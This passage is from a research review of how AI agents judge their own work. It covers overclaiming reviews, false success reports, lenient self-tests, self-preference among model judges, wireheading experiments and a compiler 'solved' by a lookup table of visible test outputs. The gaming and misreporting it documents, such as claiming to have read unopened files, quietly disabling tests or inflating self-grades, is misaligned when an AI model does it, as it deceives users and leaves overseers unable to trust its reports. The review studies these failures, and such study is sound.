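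More specific feedback works better. When the message named the failing tests, Opus 5.5 repaired 45% of its mistakes in one round, compared with 17% without the names. Repeating the message without the names for up to four rounds raised the repair rate to only 29%.

False failure messages can cancel the benefit of accurate ones. On a subset of 100 chains, Opus 5.5 completed 69% with no messages and 76% with accurate messages. It completed 67% when half of its correct submissions also received a failure message.

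The hidden tests are imperfect. A language model re-examined 1,733 doubtful failures and attributed 795 of them, about one in six of all failures in the main runs, to the test, usually because it checked for something the request had not stated. But in nearly all the doubtful cases, another attempt had passed the same tests, so few of the tests were impossible to pass. Many of the projects are also small, and developers would normally notice some of these faults by using the software.

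### Checking, catching and repairing

Luo and colleagues distinguish three things an agent must do: check its first complete solution, judge it correctly, and repair any error it finds.

| Question | Average | Range across agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did the agent check its solution? | 99.5% | 98–100% |
| If the solution was wrong, did the check catch it? | 61.4% | 49–72% |
| If the check reported an error, was there one? | 92.7% | 85–99% |
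| If the check caught a real error, was the final solution correct? | 49.4% | 24–76% |

These averages mean that the checks miss about 39 of every 100 wrong first solutions. Agents repair about 30 of the other 61 and fail to repair 31. Better error detection alone would therefore leave many tasks unfinished.

Checking and repairing still helped. The share of correct solutions rose by an average of 25 percentage points between the first complete solution and the last. Agents that repaired more of the errors they caught also completed more tasks (correlation 0.98), although a more capable model would probably do better at both.

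These checks had much lower precision than those in BOBA-Bench, about 52% compared with 92%, because the agents' first solutions were wrong far more often. They were still more informative, since they passed most correct solutions and caught most wrong ones, while checks in BOBA-Bench passed almost equally often before correct and wrong submissions. Luo and colleagues judge the first complete solution, while BOBA-Bench judges the one the agent finally submits.

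Training can improve this skill. Luo and colleagues had three Qwen models each produce a solution, then had a larger, stronger model take over to check and repair it. They trained the Qwen models on only the continuations that passed the official test. The share of tasks completed rose by 10 to 17 percentage points. The gain was 4 to 9 points smaller when they trained on solutions the stronger model had written from start to finish, perhaps because those solutions show how to correct the stronger model's mistakes rather than the Qwen models' own.

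### Reviews of files that the agent never opened

An overclaim concerns whether the agent did the work it reported, whereas the failures so far concern whether the work was right. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, define an overclaim as a final response that the agent's own record contradicts, such as a claim to have read a file that it never opened. A response can be an overclaim even if the agent's result is correct.

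OverclaimBench is a benchmark of five tasks in which an agent must review a set of files. The tasks include a security audit of a billing service and a check of mathematical proofs. All the files fit in the models' context windows, and the agent is prompted to state how it scoped its review. The researchers ran 12 models 20 times on each task. One model refused three of the tasks, which left 1,140 runs.

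A program searched each record and counted a file as touched if even one line unique to that file had reached the agent. Even by this lenient measure, 67.9% of runs left at least one file untouched. A language model then compared the agent's report with the list of files. The researchers had also planted defects in the files and counted how many the agents failed to report.

| What the agent did | Runs | Share of incomplete runs | Planted defects missed |
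| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Touched every file | 366 | – | 32% |
| Left files out and said so | 152 | 19.6% | 77% |
| Left files out without mentioning it | 213 | 27.5% | 42% |
| Left files out but claimed to have read everything | 409 | 52.8% | 58% |

The last two groups, which Smyth and colleagues call misleading, make up 80.4% of the incomplete runs. Only the last group contains overclaims in the strict sense, because failing to mention a gap is not a false statement. The misleading share of incomplete runs ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

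Agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, so an honest report did not mean the review was thorough. But the user at least knew from it that someone still had to look at the remaining files. When an agent overstated how much it had reviewed, the user had no reason to look again, even though such agents missed defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that touched every file.

In a further 1,200 runs, the researchers either required or prohibited subagents, which are additional instances of a model that take on part of the work. Requiring subagents increased the share of complete reviews but did not lead to more honest reports. When a review was still incomplete, between 83% and 100% of the reports did not disclose it, depending on the model.

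These rates probably overstate how often agents overclaim in ordinary use. Smyth and colleagues used only five tasks, which they made large and spread out because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of 8,600 real coding sessions, found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2% of them. That figure is hard to compare directly because it leaves out milder cases and includes sessions in which the agent completed everything and had nothing to misrepresent.

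### Confident wording

A user who can't read the whole record might ask another model whether the agent succeeded. As the first section described, the five judge models that Advani tested did little better than guessing.

The 9,876 customer-service conversations came from eight model families, and 1,730 of them ended in failure. In telecom, where a simulated customer could check the result independently, agents claimed success in their final message in only 3% of failures, compared with nearly half in airline and retail. Because most conversations succeeded, false reports of success occurred in only about 6% of all conversations.

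The judges gave each conversation a completion score between 0 and 1. Conversations with phrases that assert success, such as saying a refund "has been" processed, scored 0.27 to 0.36 higher, whether or not the task had been completed. Agents use the same phrases after real successes, so the wording does little to distinguish true reports of completion from false ones.

Advani tried to improve the judges by removing the agent's closing message, then everything the agent had written, and in other trials by giving the judges a checklist or the full task specification. With these changes, no judge scored above 0.65, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

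The same problem appeared in a second set of tasks, in which coding agents operated simulated apps and recorded success or failure in a database. The agents wrote no closing message that could mislead the judges, but the best judge still scored only 0.54. Here the judges tended to favour longer and more complex sequences of actions. The agents recorded success in 76% of the 1,879 failed attempts that had a recorded status. They used older models such as GPT-4o, so that rate is a poor guide to current models.

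A simple statistical classifier that used only the frequency of words or actions did better than the judges, scoring 0.83 on customer-service tasks it had not seen and 0.95 on the app tasks. But it had learned from attempts with known outcomes in the same setting, and an agent that has just invented a new kind of task has no such examples.

### A missed bug, an overclaim and an easy test

Coding agents can wrongly report completion in at least three ways, which need different remedies. Suppose a user asks for a function that reads dates in three formats.

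| Problem | What the agent does | What it reports | What would expose the problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missed bug | Tests all three formats, but not 29 February, which fails | Its tests pass, which is true | A better test |
| Overclaim | Tests two formats | It tested all three, which is false | The agent's own record |
| Easy test | Tests one ordinary date and stops | Its test passes, which is true | Comparing the test with the request |

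Cuadron and Gupta examined 300 undetected mistakes from earlier runs of five models. In at least 43 of them, the name of a test that later failed in grading had already appeared in the agent's own test output. The agent had evidence of the problem and submitted anyway, so these were not simply missed bugs.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes another borderline case. An agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported that it was done. But it had uploaded the code to a different branch from the one the user's pull request was tracking, so the requested change never reached the pull request. The record showed where the code went, but recognising the mistake also required knowing where the code should have gone. In that study, 235 of the unfaithful claims (69%) overstated success in some way.

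Fu's *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents* gives the main account of agents writing easy tests for their own work. While training and evaluating large coding agents, Fu saw them reason about which tests an evaluation would probably run. The agents then wrote a couple of easy tests and stopped as soon as those passed, leaving unusual cases untested and the real requirement unmet.

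Fu illustrates the pattern with an example from Google DeepMind. An agent must write a test and then a function that passes it. The agent's test checks only that the function returns an empty list when given an empty list, and the agent then writes a function that returns an empty list for every input. The test is correct and the function does pass it, but the function is useless.

Fu does not call this reward hacking, because the agent exploits no loophole such as rewriting a test's result, inserting the expected answers or tampering with the reward. The behaviour is still gaming in the broader sense used here if the agent gets more favourable verdicts without succeeding more often. Monitoring for tampering would miss it because each step looks legitimate.

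The evidence for how often coding agents wrongly report completion is weak. Fu's essay describes one practitioner's observations, without counts, named models or a comparison group. Fu reports that a crude loop forcing the agent to continue helps a lot, and that the problem tends to grow with model size, but gives no measurements for either claim. The essay is a good reason to look for the behaviour, but it doesn't provide enough evidence to estimate a rate.

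The sample from Cuadron and Gupta offers only indirect support. In 184 of the 300 mistakes, the agent claimed success after its last test run passed. About half of those runs used the project's full test suite, and the rest used the agent's own script or a selection of tests. But choosing a narrow test can be a sensible way to save time or an honest misjudgement of what matters. In about half of these cases, the full suite missed the mistake too.

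### What the records reveal about intent

None of these studies can establish that an agent meant to deceive anyone. Smyth and colleagues define overclaiming so that nobody has to judge intent. A record can prove that an agent never opened a file it claimed to have read, but not whether the model had detected the omission when it wrote the report or had produced the usual ending for a review without consulting the record. If the agent used subagents, it may also have repeated a false claim from one of them.

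Written reasoning gives more direct evidence. In some of the real sessions covered by *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, agents reasoned that they shouldn't disable tests and then quietly did so. Fu describes reasoning in which agents took a possible grader into account. But planning for a grader is different from planning to mislead a user, and written reasoning may leave out what led to a decision.

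Smyth and colleagues suggest, but did not test, two ways training could produce overclaims without any such plan. Graders may be unable to tell finished work from a convincing report of it, so they reward both. Alternatively, training tasks may be so easy that models always do the work they report, so they never learn what to say when they haven't done it.

OpenAI has blamed graders of the first kind for false claims by its earlier model o3, and responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 94% of incomplete reviews on OverclaimBench. The training may not have carried over to long, tedious tasks that are possible, or other parts of training may have outweighed it. Testing whether a model was responding to the grader or simply failed to notice that its work was incomplete would require giving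 it the same task and changing only who judges the work.

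## One agent under three judges: a controlled test of self-assessment

Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, gave one agent the same task under three different judges. The test was motivated by a consumer web service that an agent had run for about six weeks. The agent judged its own progress, and a new way of analysing the business counted as success. It accepted all 57 of the cycles it evaluated, while signups, payments and visits stayed flat or at zero. Park and Choi use the term "progress mirage" for cases where the agent's record shows steady progress while the real outcome stagnates or gets worse. Once a separate process checked real outcomes, the agent began releasing changes instead of analyses. However, the reward had changed along with the judge, so the case gives a reason to run an experiment but doesn't establish what caused the shift.

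### A signup page with simulated visitors

In the experiment, the agent had to edit a small website so that more visitors would sign up. It could change the landing page, the signup steps and the marketing text.

The visitors were simulated. A program measured four properties of the site: whether it had a clear signup button, how much data the page had to load, how many steps signing up took, and how long the text was. It combined these into a weighted score, x, and gave each visitor a chance of signing up of

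1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The program then counted the signups in a group of visitors. Within a run, every version of the site got the same visitors and the same random draws, so luck couldn't make a better page look worse.

The agent couldn't read the signup count or the weights, because it ran on a separate network from the simulator. Park and Choi also put a secret string on the simulator's side and searched the agent's output for it after every cycle, but never found it.

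In each cycle the agent made one change and a judge accepted or rejected it. The harness kept accepted changes and undid rejected ones. The three judges were:

- **The agent's own word.** The harness accepted any cycle in which the agent had edited the files and explained why the change would help.
- **A strong model.** A more capable model read the agent's summary, the full text of the files, the latest changes and its own earlier verdicts, but not the signup count. Its prompt told it to demand evidence, reject by default and beware of decorative additions that make a page heavier.
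- **The signup count.** A program accepted a change only if signups rose, and told the agent the numbers.

Each judge had three runs of six cycles, which makes 18 changes per judge and 54 in total.

### What each judge accepted

The agent claimed in all 54 cycles that its change would raise signups. In 30 of them, or 56%, signups fell or stayed the same. That share was the same under all three judges, so the published rates correspond to these counts:

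| | Agent's own word | Strong model | Signup count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real gains accepted | 8 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Other changes accepted | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Share of accepted changes that were not gains | 56% | 44% | 0%, by definition |
| Highest signups in a run, on average | 95.0 | 100.0 | 113.0 |
| Final signups, on average | 76.7 | 86.7 | 113.0 |

The strong model's 44% is the share of its accepted changes that were bad (4 of 9). It accepted 40% of the bad changes (4 of 10). Park and Choi also report that it rejected 38% of the real improvements (3 of 8).

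In the terms of the first section, this judge had t = 0.63 and f = 0.40, so a favourable verdict multiplied the odds of a real gain by only about 1.6, compared with about nine for the language-model check in the kitchen game. Its precision was 56%, while accepting everything would have given 44%. Park and Choi had decided in advance that they would say a strong judge closes the gap if its share of bad acceptances was within five percentage points of the signup count's. This judge missed that threshold by 39 points.

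In their discussion, Park and Choi describe the strong model's verdicts as effectively independent of whether signups rose. The model accepted 63% of the changes that raised signups and 40% of the others, but 18 changes are too few to show whether that difference is real. A judge that accepted nine of them at random would do at least this well nearly a third of the time.

One run in which the agent judged its own work shows how the losses built up. The agent removed two unnecessary steps, added a clear signup button and dropped a verification step, and signups rose from 33 to 104. It then added a line about how popular the product was, an email box and a customer testimonial. Each of these additions lowered signups, which ended at 91. Across the three runs, signups fell by an average of 19% from their peak. Although the agent couldn't tell when to stop, its work was still useful, because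 signups ended at more than twice the starting average of 33.3.

The signup count's perfect record is guaranteed by its rule, which allows only changes that raise signups, so signups cannot fall. The final signup level is a real result, but the three runs ended at 130, 117 and 92, so some of the signup count's lead could be chance. When Park and Choi repeated these runs and told the agent only whether each change had passed, final signups averaged 110.0. This suggests that most of the benefit came from undoing bad changes, not from the numbers in the feedback. In an early version of the experiment, rejected changes stayed on the site, and final signups did not differ clearly between the judges.

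### A task with visible success

Park and Choi added a control task that they expected the strong model to do well on. The site now had to meet five written requirements: a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three steps, and between 40 and 80 words of text. Every judge had the list, and the files showed whether the site met it.

The strong model made no mistakes, accepting every change that met a further requirement and rejecting the rest. In an earlier version, 17% of the accepted changes had brought no gain, but the judge had seen only part of the files.

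When changes were accepted on the agent's own word, half of them brought no gain. These did less harm than similar changes did on the main task, because most were extras, such as polished wording, on a site that already met all five requirements.

The agent was never asked to compare its change with the list, so its failed verdict may not reflect bias, even though the evidence was in plain view. The harness accepted any edit that came with an explanation, and an agent that has just tried to improve a page will naturally explain why the page is better. A fair test of self-assessment would give the agent's model the same prompt as the strong judge and let it reject its own changes.

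### Evidence or a better judge?

One strong judge did poorly without seeing the outcome and well with a visible standard. Park and Choi conclude that what a judge can see matters more than how good it is, but their results don't establish this because the experiment has no weaker judge for comparison. Accepting the agent's own word doesn't provide one, since it involves no judging. Separating the two factors would take a weak and a strong judge, each tested with and without the evidence.

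The control task was also easier because checking off five requirements takes much less skill than predicting how visitors will behave. On the main task, the strong model could already see or work out all four properties that determined signups, but it didn't know their weights. For example, it accepted a styled banner and a list of benefits that reduced signups by 23 because they made the page heavier. It might have learned from such mistakes if it had seen the results, but it saw only its earlier verdicts.

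Park and Choi chose the weights and acknowledge that other weights would have produced different error rates. They defend their choice by arguing that real websites behave similarly. They cite research on online experiments in which, by some reports, about two thirds of the ideas experts found plausible had no effect or made things worse.

Some of the strong model's rejections may have been sensible. It refused to drop an email verification step because the extra signups would be unverified, and many site owners would agree. It also rejected two rewrites because it suspected broken links. The simulated visitors couldn't have noticed a broken link, since working links are not among the four properties. The signup count is an external check, but an agent could still game it by attracting worthless signups.

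The simulator also made the evidence unusually easy to interpret. Suppose a change to a real site raises the signup rate from 10% to 11%, and 1,000 people see each version. The better version would still get no more signups than the old one about a quarter of the time, and a program that accepts only increases would reject a real gain. So even a judge with the right numbers needs some skill in interpreting them.

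### Giving the judge tools

*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes judges that use tools to find missing facts, inspect evidence or test whether an answer works. Park and Choi did not test such a judge, and whether one would close the gap in their experiment depends on what its tools can reach. With a browser, the strong model could have clicked the links it suspected, much as Anthropic's separate evaluator clicks through an application. But clicking through the page would not have revealed that a testimonial puts visitors off, because the judge would need the signup count to learn that.

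Tests on other tasks suggest that tools help judges but leave many errors. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared judges on 155 tasks involving web searches, files, databases and office software, using F1, which combines precision with the share of real successes accepted and has a maximum of 1. Judges with tools scored 0.13 higher on average than judges that only read text, but reached only 0.72. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a system that runs checks and keeps the evidence for each verdict. On 445 attempts at command-line tasks, this system was more accurate than the best of the score-only model judges it was compared with.

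For known tasks, a program that reads the application's state directly can judge success more accurately than a language model. In *OpenComputer*, hand-written programs agreed with people on 113 of 120 attempts at using desktop software, while a language-model judge agreed on 95. However, someone has to write a program for each task.

A judge can also fail to use the evidence it has. Cuadron and Gupta's reviewers could run tests but did little better than guessing. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, show one way this happens. They gave four judges tools for inspecting the results of an agent's work, then added a false note saying that an expert had reached the opposite verdict. Depending on the judge and the benchmark, the note overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that were correct without it.

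In one case, a judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had been moved correctly, then failed the attempt because of the note. In 67% and 75% of their harmful reversals, the two Claude judges likewise investigated, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the supposed expert. An agent's confident report could influence a judge in the same way, but probably less strongly. Notes attributed to another language model had less effect than notes attributed to an expert, and false claims of failure did more damage than false claims of success on four of the five benchmarks.

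More reasoning doesn't reliably make up for a missing check. Among the agents that Advani studied, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model that reasons at length before it answers, had the highest rate of false success, claiming success in 79% of its failures. It often reasoned that the task was complete but didn't check the database.

### Do models favour their own work?

Even with good evidence, a model might judge work leniently because it produced that work. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 compare summaries of news articles. The models tended to favour their own summaries, and GPT-4 could distinguish its own summaries from others with 73.5% accuracy. Training GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own writing better strengthened this preference roughly in proportion, which suggests that models prefer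 their own work because they recognise it.

Later research found a simpler explanation for much of the effect. A model that gets a hard question wrong may also be unable to recognise a better answer. It will then often choose its own wrong answer, but it might also choose another model's. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov et al., 2026) tested this by replacing the judge's inferior answer with an equally unsuccessful one from another model. On average, 89.6% of the apparent self-preference remained, so that share could not have come from the judge favouring its own work.

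The effect reversed in the news-summary setting that Panickssery and colleagues had used. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 favoured their own inferior summaries 18 to 23 percentage points less than other models' inferior summaries. But some self-preference remained on other tasks, especially among larger Qwen models.

Models may also share a general preference for model-written text. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which five older models chose between descriptions written by people and by models. The models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, depending on the model, while people chose them 36% of the time. Beyond this shared preference, models favoured their own text by just 1.9 percentage points, and the true figure could be zero. Using a judge from another company would not remove a preference that all the models share.

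The evidence is mixed. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that self-preference persists when judges grade against a rubric and is stronger when a judge recognises the work as its own. On a coding benchmark, self-preference measured 1.88 for recognised work, where 1 means no preference.

### What changes when the model knows the work is its own

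Comparing different pieces of work always leaves some doubt about their quality. Two studies avoid this by keeping the work the same and changing only who appears to have done it.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models choose story ingredients from a fixed list, so writing style could not reveal the author. Without authorship labels, the models showed no overall preference for their own choices after the researchers adjusted for quality and each judge's strictness. Identical selections scored 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale when the prompt labeled them as the judge's own rather than another model's, whether or not the label was true.

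Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that where the work appears in a conversation can matter more than a label. They asked models to rate code patches, either in the conversation where the model had written them or in a new one where the user presented them. They measured how well the ratings separated working patches from broken ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

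| Where the model rates its own patch | Separation |
| --- | --- |
| In the same response that contains the patch | 0.89 |
| In its next response | 0.92 |
| In a new conversation | 0.99 |

The drop came mainly from higher ratings for broken patches. When a model rated another model's patches, the score was 0.99 even when the conversation made them look like its own. In another test, models were five times more likely to approve patches with security flaws when they judged them as their own earlier work. Giving one model more room to reason had no consistent effect.

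Simply telling a model that it had written a patch changed the average rating little, typically by less than half a point out of ten. The apparent conflict with Chae and colleagues' result is modest. When they repeated their experiment with research proposals, the label raised the overall score by only 0.2 points out of ten. Labels may also matter more for story ideas than for code, because a judge can check less in a story idea.

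### Telling bias from missing evidence

Khullar and colleagues' experiment isolates bias. The patch and the evidence stay the same, but the verdict improves when the patch no longer looks like the model's own work, so missing evidence cannot explain the improvement.

Park and Choi's strong model had not made the changes and judged them separately from the agent, but it still accepted four that lowered signups. Bias towards its own work probably doesn't explain this, although a preference for model output, shared across models, could have contributed. The simplest explanation is that it failed to predict how visitors would respond.

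Roytburg and colleagues' results show that a judge that can't tell good answers from bad ones may appear to favour itself. Bias and an inability to judge quality can also occur together, as when an agent rates its own page in the conversation where it wrote it, without signup figures. Moving the review to a new conversation takes little effort and should reduce the bias. But a model that thinks testimonials attract customers will probably approve the testimonial there too, until someone shows it that signups fell.

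## What the cases share, where they differ, and when self-grading rewards gaming

The table below compares the eight cases. R-Zero stands for self-play training and OpenSkill for skill libraries, because researchers counted the errors in both.

| Case | Who sets the task | Who supplies the check | What the check sees | What the verdict changes | Measured error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
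| Voyager | GPT-4 | GPT-4, with a prompt from the researchers | The agent's state after the attempt | Task lists and skill library | Unknown; 2 of 20 acceptances were false in VoyagerVision, a later rebuild |
| LMA3 | ChatGPT | ChatGPT, with a prompt from the researchers | Every command and the game's response | Stored action sequences | 4 of 55 acceptances were false |
| Self-Challenging | Llama-3.1-8B | The same model, as a test program | The shop's database or the agent's answer | Model weights | No false completions in 50 labelled attempts |
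| R-Zero | A copy of the solver's base model | The solver, by majority vote | Ten of the solver's own answers | Model weights | 21% of labels were wrong in round one, 37% in round three |
| OpenSkill | A benchmark | Another session of the same model | Output files and facts from the web | Whether the agent revises its skills | 25 of 58 acceptances were false |
| Anthropic's feature list | A person sets the aim, Claude the features | Claude | The running website, except alert boxes | What later sessions work on | No published rate |
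| Cuadron and Gupta's coding agents | A benchmark | The agent, by writing and choosing tests | The code and the test output | When the agent submits | 8.3% of submissions after a passing test run were wrong |
| Park and Choi's website agent | The researchers | The agent, by its own word | Its explanation of the change | Which changes stay on the site | 10 of 18 accepted changes brought no gain |

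The figures in the last column can't be used to rank the agents, because they count different things and the agents succeeded at different rates. Each figure required a second source of answers, such as people's labels, GPT-4o, hidden tests or a signup counter. Voyager and Anthropic's harness, which have the most open-ended tasks, have no error rate of their own because nobody had a ready-made test. Their designers used self-verification for the same reason. Among the measured cases, false completions were rare when the goal was concrete and the environment recorded the result, as in LMA3's kitchen. They made up about half of all acceptances when the check relied on a guess about something the agent couldn't see, such as OpenSkill's real tests or the reactions of website visitors. Access to evidence was not always enough. The coding agents could run their code, but a passing test hardly changed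 the odds that the work was right.

### More ways to a favourable verdict

The share of attempts that a check accepts is

a = s·t + (1 − s)·f

where s is the real success rate, t the share of successes that pass and f the share of failures that pass. If someone else has fixed the task and the check, an agent can raise a in two ways. It can succeed more often, or it can produce more of the failures that the check wrongly accepts, which raises f.

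An agent that chooses its own task can pick an easier one, or one so vague that few attempts would fail the check. If it also writes the check, it can write a lenient one. The table starts with a hard task that the agent completes 20% of the time and a check with t = 0.9 and f = 0.1.

| What the agent does | Real success | Accepted | Share of acceptances that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attempts the hard task | 20% | 26% | 69% |
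| Improves at the hard task | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| Learns to exploit the check, so that f rises to 0.9 | 20% | 90% | 20% |
| Switches to an easy task | 95% | 86% | 99% |
| Keeps the hard task but writes a check that accepts everything | 20% | 100% | 20% |

Raising real success from 20% to 50%, a large improvement, adds only 24 points to the acceptance rate, while switching to the easy task adds 60 and switching to the lenient check adds 74. Even a perfect agent would gain from the lenient check, because the original check rejects a tenth of real successes.

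Easy tasks are harder to recognise as a problem than lenient checks, because nearly all the agent's verdicts on them are true. An auditor who looked only at precision would see it rise from 69% to 99% when the agent gave up on the hard task. Choosing easy tasks is gaming when the number of completed tasks is supposed to measure something else, such as what the agent can do or how much it has done for its owner. It isn't always gaming, since a sensible curriculum begins with easy tasks.

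Vague tasks, such as LMA3's "waste food", cause a different difficulty, because s has no definite value.

The cases give agents different opportunities to game their own grading, depending on whether they choose the tasks, the checks, or both. Voyager and LMA3 choose their tasks, but researchers wrote the prompts for their critics. The coding agents on BOBA-Bench choose the tests but not the requests. Claude writes both the features and the tests in Anthropic's first harness. An agent may never use the opportunities it has.

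### When an error becomes an incentive

A lenient check creates an incentive to game it only if something selects for favourable verdicts. In training, the verdict determines which behaviour becomes more likely. In a skill library, it determines which programs are kept, and in a retry loop, it determines which attempt the agent submits. A reported score also contributes to selection if a developer uses it to decide which version of an agent to keep.

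Whether self-grading rewards gaming depends partly on what each system selects. Voyager can't train GPT-4 to exploit the critic, because GPT-4's weights never change, but the harness still keeps whichever program passes. LMA3 selects the shortest action sequence credited with achieving a goal. In the Self-Challenging method, training can reward the executor for exploiting a test, but not the challenger for writing a lenient one.

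A model with fixed weights can therefore repeat a mistake many times without being rewarded for it. But if graders in earlier training rewarded convincing reports of unfinished work, the model may have learned to write them then, and removing the reward from the current loop would not remove the habit.

Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested the effect of the reward directly. Wireheading means manipulating the measurement of reward instead of doing the task. They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to do single-digit arithmetic, classify film reviews as positive or negative, and summarise news articles in one sentence. In two of the conditions, which used the same prompts, the model gave an answer and then graded it from 0 to 1. One condition used that grade as the reward, and the other used an external score instead.

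On summaries, the models' grades exceeded the external score by about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and by about 0.55 when it was ignored. More than half of the gap was therefore present without any incentive to inflate grades. Some of that may not be overconfidence, because the external score measured word overlap with a reference summary, and a good summary in different words scores low. The extra 0.37 is better evidence of the incentive's effect, since only the use of the grade differed. Part of this increase came from worse summaries rather than higher grades, as Llama's accuracy ended near 0.05 when it graded itself for reward, compared with about 0.20 when it trained on the external score alone.

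Inflation was much smaller where the right answer was clear. On film reviews it was about 0.20 when the grade was the reward, and on both of the clearer tasks it was near zero or negative when the grade was ignored. Mistral kept an arithmetic accuracy of 0.75 while inflating its grades, so a model can do the task and also game its grade.

Africa and Ting also prove that manipulation is the best policy when an action that guarantees a reward of 1 is always available and honest work earns an average of at most r, which is less than 1. An agent that manipulates the reward at every step collects the maximum possible total. If it does one step of honest work and then returns to manipulation, it loses at least 1 − r on average. An agent that averages 0.9 from honest work still loses 0.1 per honest step, so getting better at the task reduces the incentive to manipulate but doesn't remove it.

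Africa and Ting's experiment is an extreme case because the agent writes the verdict itself, with no test program or critic. The models are also small. Africa and Ting warn that a more capable model might inflate its grades even when training ignores them, if it recognised that the grades affect whether people deploy it, but they did not test this.

### What an external test leaves open

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) helps test whether gaming comes only from agents choosing their own tasks and checks. It evaluated coding agents under roughly the opposite conditions, with fixed tasks and external tests. Its 30 programming tasks range from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agent gets a written specification and a set of visible tests, which it can run any number of times. A second set of tests stays hidden.

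The visible tests mostly check one feature at a time, while the hidden ones combine features. In a database task, for example, the visible tests check separately whether a query can join two tables, group the rows and filter the groups. A hidden test does all three in one query. The specification already requires such combinations, so a program that meets it should pass both sets. Zhao and colleagues measure the gap:

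gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Nearly all the agents scored close to the maximum on the visible tests, but their hidden scores varied widely. The gap between visible and hidden scores was larger on larger projects. The 90th-percentile gap, which only a tenth of runs exceed, grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program, though the fitted trend accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

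The clearest case of gaming came from a task to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a computer. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and saved the outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" only looked up each program and returned the saved output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

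The search method that ran Codex had earlier produced a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search dropped the compiler for the table because the table scored higher on the visible tests. No model weights changed during the search, so selecting among finished programs was enough to reward the exploit.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but part of it is ordinary failure. Deliberate exploits like the table were rare. More often, agents wrote a separate piece of code for each feature, and the pieces didn't work together. Because of this, one database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. An agent might build such a program because the visible tests reward it, or because it can't design a better one. Weaker models had larger gaps, which fits either explanation.

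A compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision shows how a gap can arise without any exploit. Its developer had never used SpecBench and relied on an established suite of more than 900 test programs. On SpecBench, the compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Most of its failures involved invalid programs, which it accepted instead of reporting an error. The established suite contained only valid programs, so Claude and its supervisor never saw a test fail because of the missing error checks.

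Adding visible tests helped with some tasks but not others. When Zhao and colleagues added tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on one database task but grew by 25 points on the compiler task. An agent can learn from a test what is missing and still be unable to build it.

External checking therefore prevents the agent from choosing its own task and check, but the agent can still exploit errors in the check. Hidden tests reveal the exploit because the agent hasn't worked towards them. If a search method chose programs by their hidden test scores, it would start to favour programs that exploit any errors in those tests.

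### The delusion box and the reply to it

The same problem has an older theoretical form, in which an agent controls what it perceives. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau described a "delusion box" that lets an agent rewrite its observations before they reach it, and asked which kinds of ideal agent would use it.

A reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as part of its observations, so it can program the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. Let P be the probability that the agent assigns to having such a box, and r the average reward it expects if it has one but doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Not using it is worth at most P·r + (1 − P), even if the agent would get full reward in a world without a box. The first quantity is larger when

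P > 1 / (2 − r)

An agent that expects an honest reward of 0.5 will use the box by the time it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists. If it expects an honest reward of 0.9, the threshold is about 91%.

Ring and Orseau argue that two other agents would also use the box. One pursues a goal defined by its observations, so it produces the shortest series of observations that counts as success. The other tries to predict its observations, so it makes them predictable. An agent that seeks knowledge would not keep using the box, because the box can show only what the agent has programmed and would hide the rest of the world. An agent that sets its own tasks to learn might be protected in the same way, but only if it values what it learns more than the number of tasks it has marked complete.

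The standard reply is that an agent has no reason to deceive itself if it judges the future by its present goals. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) prove a version of this in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. In their example, a chess-playing agent finds a bug that lets it replace its goal with one that gives every outcome the highest score. The agent makes the change if it judges each future by the goal it will have at that time. If it judges by its present goal of winning at chess, it leaves the goal alone, because it foresees that its later self would no longer care about winning and would play badly.

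The agent must both use its present goal and predict how the change would affect its later behaviour. Without that prediction, it is indifferent to the change and might make it by accident.

This result covers an agent that could change its goals, whereas the delusion box changes what the agent sees. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their chess player might still alter the chess program so that it reports a win.

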